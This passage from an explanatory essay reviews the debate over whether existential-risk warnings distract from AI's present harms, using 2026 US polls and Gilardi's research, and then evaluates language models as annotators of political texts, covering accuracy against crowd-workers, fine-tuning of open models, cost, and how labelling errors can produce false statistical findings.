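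Swoboda and colleagues defend the summit similarly, pointing out that climate summits put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The comparison works for a biased hiring system, which a national court can deal with, but less well for the workers and raw materials in AI's supply chains, because those cross borders too.

Their broader reply divides the distraction argument into four supposed effects of existential-risk talk: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by executives, companies steering discussion toward the future, and politicians legislating for the future. For each effect, they ask whether it is real, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

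This method works well for executives. AI executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in policy on their industries, and they usually played risks down. Wealth and power therefore explain the prominence of AI executives better than talk of extinction does. The reply is weaker on companies. One of its examples is Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that Google reacts to a present harm when it is publicly embarrassing, but it doesn't show what Google's lobbyists discuss with ministers.

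Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence about public interest and funding from a 2023 analysis by someone who works in AI governance and leans toward the existential-risk side. Google searches for AI ethics and for most of its best-known advocates and organisations held steady or grew after that spring's warnings. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million over two years to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. Both grants were larger per year than the foundation's 2021 grants to the same groups.

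These figures make a sudden collapse in support for work on present harms very unlikely. They cannot rule out a smaller loss, because ChatGPT had increased interest in the whole field. Foundations also take months to decide, so a change in priorities might not have appeared by the end of 2023. Grants to campaign groups also do not show whether regulators have moved staff to other work.

The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves the institutional question open but suggests a possible mechanism for this kind of distraction: describing AI as if it had a mind makes a hostile machine easy to imagine, and a vivid danger may attract more attention than a flawed dataset. The institutional version of the distraction hypothesis remains plausible, but nobody has yet shown that such distraction happens.

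### What Americans worried about in 2026

Polls in the United States show little sign that the public lost interest in AI's present harms as warnings of catastrophe became more common.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, almost the same share as in March.

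Jobs are a common worry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reported a February and March survey of 1,330 adult citizens, in which 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours to AI. In the autumn, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported concern about jobs among supporters of both parties. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans feared for jobs but welcomed scientific advances, and wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported a Chapman University survey that found more fear of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or cyberterrorism.

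The questions differ too much to rank these worries against each other. The Quinnipiac University Poll did ask people to choose, and 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents. This does not show that people worry more about immediate harms than existential ones, because the first answer also covers someone using AI to make a biological weapon.

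The polls are more useful as an update to the 2024 experiments, whose participants might have found warnings of catastrophe too far-fetched to be distracting. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans took the danger at least somewhat seriously, and concern about jobs was still widespread. Without a randomised comparison, nobody can tell whether people would have been more concerned about jobs if they had heard less about extinction.

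They also suggest that voters leave politicians a lot of freedom to decide which problem to tackle. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Someone with that opinion might want protection for workers, limits on the most powerful models, or both. When respondents compared how Kamala Harris and Donald Trump would handle eight policy areas, Democrats and Republicans disagreed least about AI regulation. This may not last. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported in September that 53% of Democrats called AI's risks very serious, against 29% of Republicans. But if neither party owns the issue yet, the debate over what kind of problem AI is remains fairly open.

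### Gilardi's lecture in Bologna

Gilardi combined his work on public opinion and on research in his keynote at a winter school on AI and political upheaval on 3 December 2025. According to the abstract, the University of Bologna's *Problem Definition in the Digital Democracy* (2025), existential-risk narratives add to public concern about job loss, bias and misinformation instead of displacing it. The abstract also reports that interdisciplinary contributions to science are declining and that teams made up only of computer scientists increasingly dominate. Gilardi attributes these patterns to media logic, institutional incentives and a lack of transparency, which reinforce particular ways of framing a problem, often prematurely. He concludes that more accountable governance of technology depends on recognising this.

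Both summaries somewhat overstate the studies' findings. Concern about immediate harms rose in the first of the three experiments, but the later ones did not reliably repeat this, so it is safer to say that existential-risk narratives "do not displace" that concern than that they "add to" it. The marked decline in research was in the contribution of teams with social scientists or humanists, while other mixed teams accounted for about a quarter of societal content throughout. The causes he names are plausible, but neither the experiments nor the analysis of papers measured them.

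His worry about premature framing is the most useful part for regulation, and it applies even if existential risk distracts nobody. If a government consults only computer scientists about regulating hiring software, they may well propose a limit on the difference in error rates between men and women, which they know how to measure. A labour lawyer might have asked whether employers should be allowed to use software to reject people at all. Once the limit is law, that question is much harder to raise.

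## Language models as a tool for classifying political texts

The study of Swiss politics and the analysis of AI papers both depended on text annotation, which means labelling texts by features such as topic, stance or frame according to written instructions. From 2023, Gilardi and his team tested whether language models could do this.

Research on frames requires many labeled texts. Gilardi's team had collected 2.6 million tweets on content moderation, posted between January 2020 and April 2021. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about 20 tweets a day. If one in ten used a particular frame, there would be about two a day, too few to show whether the frame became more common after Twitter banned Donald Trump. The full collection has more than 5,000 tweets a day.

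Before 2023 a researcher could hire two kinds of people to label texts. Trained annotators, often students, usually did the job well but cost a lot. Crowd-workers, who do small paid tasks on sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), were much cheaper, but their labels were often not good enough for complex tasks or for languages other than English. In many projects, trained annotators labelled a small reference set, crowd-workers labelled more texts, and the researcher trained a classifier on the result.

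### ChatGPT against crowd-workers

In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave the same instructions to MTurk workers and to GPT-3.5, the model they used to test ChatGPT. The 6,183 texts came from four datasets: 2,382 tweets from the content moderation collection, 339 similar tweets from January 2023, 1,856 tweets by members of the US Congress, and 1,606 newspaper articles. The team added the 2023 tweets because the older texts might have been in GPT-3.5's training data.

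There were several tasks, though not every dataset suited all of them:

- relevance: whether a text is about content moderation or, for the Congress tweets, about politics;
- topic: which of six subjects a tweet deals with;
- stance: what a tweet's writer thinks of Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts;
- frames: whether a text presents content moderation as a problem, a solution or neither, and which of 14 broader frames, such as morality or security, it uses.

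Even deciding whether a tweet is relevant to content moderation is harder than it sounds. A Trump tweet that Twitter had marked as "disputed" counted as irrelevant because it was an example of moderated content but did not discuss moderation.

Two crowd-workers labelled each text. GPT-3.5 labelled it four times, twice at a temperature of 1 and twice at 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. On average, GPT-3.5's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd-workers'. Its accuracy in judging relevance ranged from 59% for the 2023 tweets to 83% for the Congress tweets. Two runs of GPT-3.5 gave the same label 91% of the time at the higher temperature and 97% at the lower one. Two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time, and two crowd-workers 56%.

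The model was also about thirty times cheaper, at roughly $0.003 a label. At that price, labeling each of the 2.6 million tweets once would cost about $7,800, compared with about $234,000 for crowd-workers. Few political scientists could afford $234,000, and each further question about the same tweets would cost as much again.

### What accuracy and agreement measured

Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with trained annotators, counting only texts on which both annotators agreed. This is reasonable, since a text on which two trained people disagree may have no right answer. But a researcher labeling a whole collection cannot leave out the ambiguous texts, so accuracy on the full 2.6 million tweets would probably be lower.

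Agreement between two runs of one model is weaker evidence of quality than it may seem, because the runs are more like one person answering twice than two people answering independently. A program that called every tweet relevant would always agree with itself, but it would be only 59% accurate on a later version of the 2020–21 data, in which 59% of the tweets are relevant. GPT-3.5 was 70% accurate on the 2020–21 tweets, a smaller improvement than its near-perfect consistency might suggest.

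The size of the advantage over crowd-workers may also depend on how the team scored a text when its two crowd-workers disagreed, which the article's methods section does not explain. Suppose two workers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right 70% of the time. Both will be right on 49% of the texts. Their accuracy is therefore 70% if each answer is scored separately, but only 49% if every disagreement counts as an error.

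### The case for smaller classifiers

Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?*, used tweets from American news organisations to test two other tasks: deciding whether a tweet was political, and deciding whether it contained an "exemplar", a person whom a journalist quotes about a story or mentions to illustrate it. They compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models with classifiers they had trained on hand-labelled tweets.

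A classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, did best on both tasks. GPT-4 matched it on political content but did very badly on exemplars. With one prompt, its recall was as low as 0.1, meaning it found only one exemplar in ten. Trained annotators had agreed well on the same task, so a task that is clear to people can still be hard for a model. The team recommended that researchers label texts by hand and train a classifier on them, as Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko did for their study of AI papers.

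The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4. The prompt that produced its worst result named the categories without defining them, and few people would guess what "exemplar" means in communication research. DistilBERT was also trained on hundreds of labelled tweets, while the language models were given a handful of examples at most. But the result shows that success at recognising tweets about content moderation does not guarantee success at another task that looks just as simple.

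### Open models and fine-tuning

Gilardi's team also studied how labelled examples could help a language model. *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation* (Alizadeh, Kubli et al., 2024), which Gilardi co-wrote, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with open models on eleven tasks. The open models, which anyone can download, included Meta's LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2 and Google's FLAN-T5.

The researchers tried three approaches. In zero-shot annotation, the model receives only the instructions and the text. In few-shot annotation, the prompt also includes labelled examples, in this case two per category, with an explanation of each label. Fine-tuning uses examples to change the model itself.

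Few-shot prompts made little difference. With them, the two GPT models gained accuracy on six tasks and lost it on five. Changing the temperature could matter more. On the stance task, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.2 raised LLaMA-1's accuracy from 53.7% to 70.7%.

Fine-tuning worked better. A language model consists largely of big tables of numbers, called weight matrices, and changing all of them requires a lot of computing power. The team instead froze each matrix W and trained two much smaller matrices, A and B, to correct it:

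- adapted matrix = W + 2BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the team's settings, B would be 4,096 by 16 and A would be 16 by 4,096, so together they would contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. In training, the model receives a text and predicts its label, and the software then adjusts A and B to make the annotators' label more likely. The team also stored W at lower precision, which let them fine-tune a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 on a single data-centre chip.

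They used between 50 and 1,500 training examples, depending on the task. Fine-tuned open models matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but trailed fine-tuned GPT-3.5. With 100 examples, average accuracy rose by 19.1% for GPT-3.5 and 12.4% for FLAN-T5. Fine-tuned FLAN-T5 fell short of zero-shot GPT-3.5 on only one task, deciding whether the 2023 tweets framed content moderation as a problem or a solution. Scholars of framing care most about this kind of task, but the test contained only 100 tweets, so it could measure accuracy only to within about ten points.

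Alizadeh and colleagues recommend open models for reasons besides accuracy. A downloaded model stays the same, so researchers can repeat an analysis later, which they can't do if a company changes or withdraws its model. They can also run an open model on their own computers, so confidential texts never reach an outside company. Cost is a weaker reason because, although open models are free to download, the largest one in the study needed three expensive chips for fine-tuning, while OpenAI charged about $1.20 to fine-tune GPT-3.5 on 100 examples.

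### What newer models changed

In *JEV versus LLMs*, Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) repeated the relevance task with current models. The table compares their results with those for GPT-3.5, though the sets of tweets differ slightly. The last row gives the share of tweets on which the two trained annotators agreed.

| | 2020–21 tweets | January 2023 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 59% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, an open model | 88.2% | 79.6% |
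| GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| Agreement between trained annotators | 93.9% | 85.6% |

Some of the improvement could come from memorization, because the team published the labels in 2023 and newer models' training data may include them. But the improvement is large enough that the claim that language models outperform crowd-workers looks safer than it did in 2023, at least for short English texts on familiar subjects. Prices have fallen even further. GPT-6 Luna costs between $0.017 and $0.034 per thousand labels, so labelling all 2.6 million tweets would cost between $44 and $88.

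Researchers can save still more money by putting many texts into one prompt. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight models on Gilardi's tweets. For six of them, labelling 100 tweets per prompt instead of one reduced costs by over 80% and lowered accuracy by less than two points. Two small OpenAI models lost 27 to 36 points on the largest batches, so batching is only safe if the researcher checks the model first.

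Qwen3.8-27B comes within five points of GPT-6 Luna without fine-tuning, which weakens the case for fine-tuning. But Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues' preference for small classifiers still has some support. Denney and DiGiuseppe also tested how well models find BBC articles about conflict, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. ConfliBERT, a small model specialised in texts about conflict, had scored 0.68 in earlier research, while GPT-6 Luna stayed below 0.33.

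### How small errors lead to wrong conclusions

Political scientists usually label texts to answer another question, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely than others to present content moderation as a problem. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 tweets of each kind, and 400 in each group present it as a problem. A model labels all of them correctly except for 50 neutral tweets about Trump, which it labels as presenting a problem because his name so often appears in complaints about censorship. The model's accuracy is 97.5%, but the researcher finds that 45% of tweets about Trump present moderation as a problem, compared with 40% of the others. This difference is statistically significant (P ≈ 0.02), but it comes entirely from the model's errors. If the model had made 25 such errors in each group, the researcher would have correctly found no difference.

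It therefore matters whether the errors are related to the things the researcher is comparing. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) makes this point formally for regression, and adds that the choice of model then affects the result because each model makes different errors. Checking overall totals may not reveal the problem. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models. One estimated the share of hate speech exactly right because its many misses and false alarms cancelled out. All three underestimated opposition to abortion by 24 to 40 percentage points, mostly by labelling opponents as neutral.

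Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often language models' labelling errors change a study's conclusion. They tested 2,361 hypotheses from 37 annotation tasks, including Gilardi's, with human labels and with labels from each of 18 models. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none, and missed or reversed 36% of the differences that human labels showed. The average of these two error rates, 31%, was about the lowest of any model.

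That average probably overstates how often a model would seriously mislead someone. If a P value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's, the results count as contradictory, although the evidence is nearly the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they were still frequent further from it, and high accuracy didn't prevent them. On the Congress tweets, one model scored an F1 of 0.96 for relevance and still had a 16% risk of a wrong conclusion. For the 14 broader frames in the content moderation tweets, the risk exceeded 65% with some models.

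Gilardi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a model might label entire collections of texts. Models can now do this for less than the price of a textbook, but researchers still need people to label some of the texts. Statistical corrections can use a hand-labelled sample to estimate a model's errors and adjust the result. In Baumann and colleagues' tests, these corrections reduced false positives to about the usual 5%, but made researchers miss many more real differences. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk of error, about 20%.

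A dishonest researcher could also often get the result they want by choosing a particular model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering the model and prompt, much as Hoes and Gilardi preregistered their hypotheses.

Labelling errors could easily create false evidence for the distraction hypothesis. Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles on biased algorithms in the month before a prominent warning about extinction and another 100 in the month after, but 30 of the later ones also mention the warning. If the language model can give each article only one label and labels those 30 as existential risk, coverage of bias will appear to fall by 30% although it hasn't changed. A researcher could avoid this by allowing an article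 to have both labels and by checking the model's labels against a hand-labelled sample from each month.
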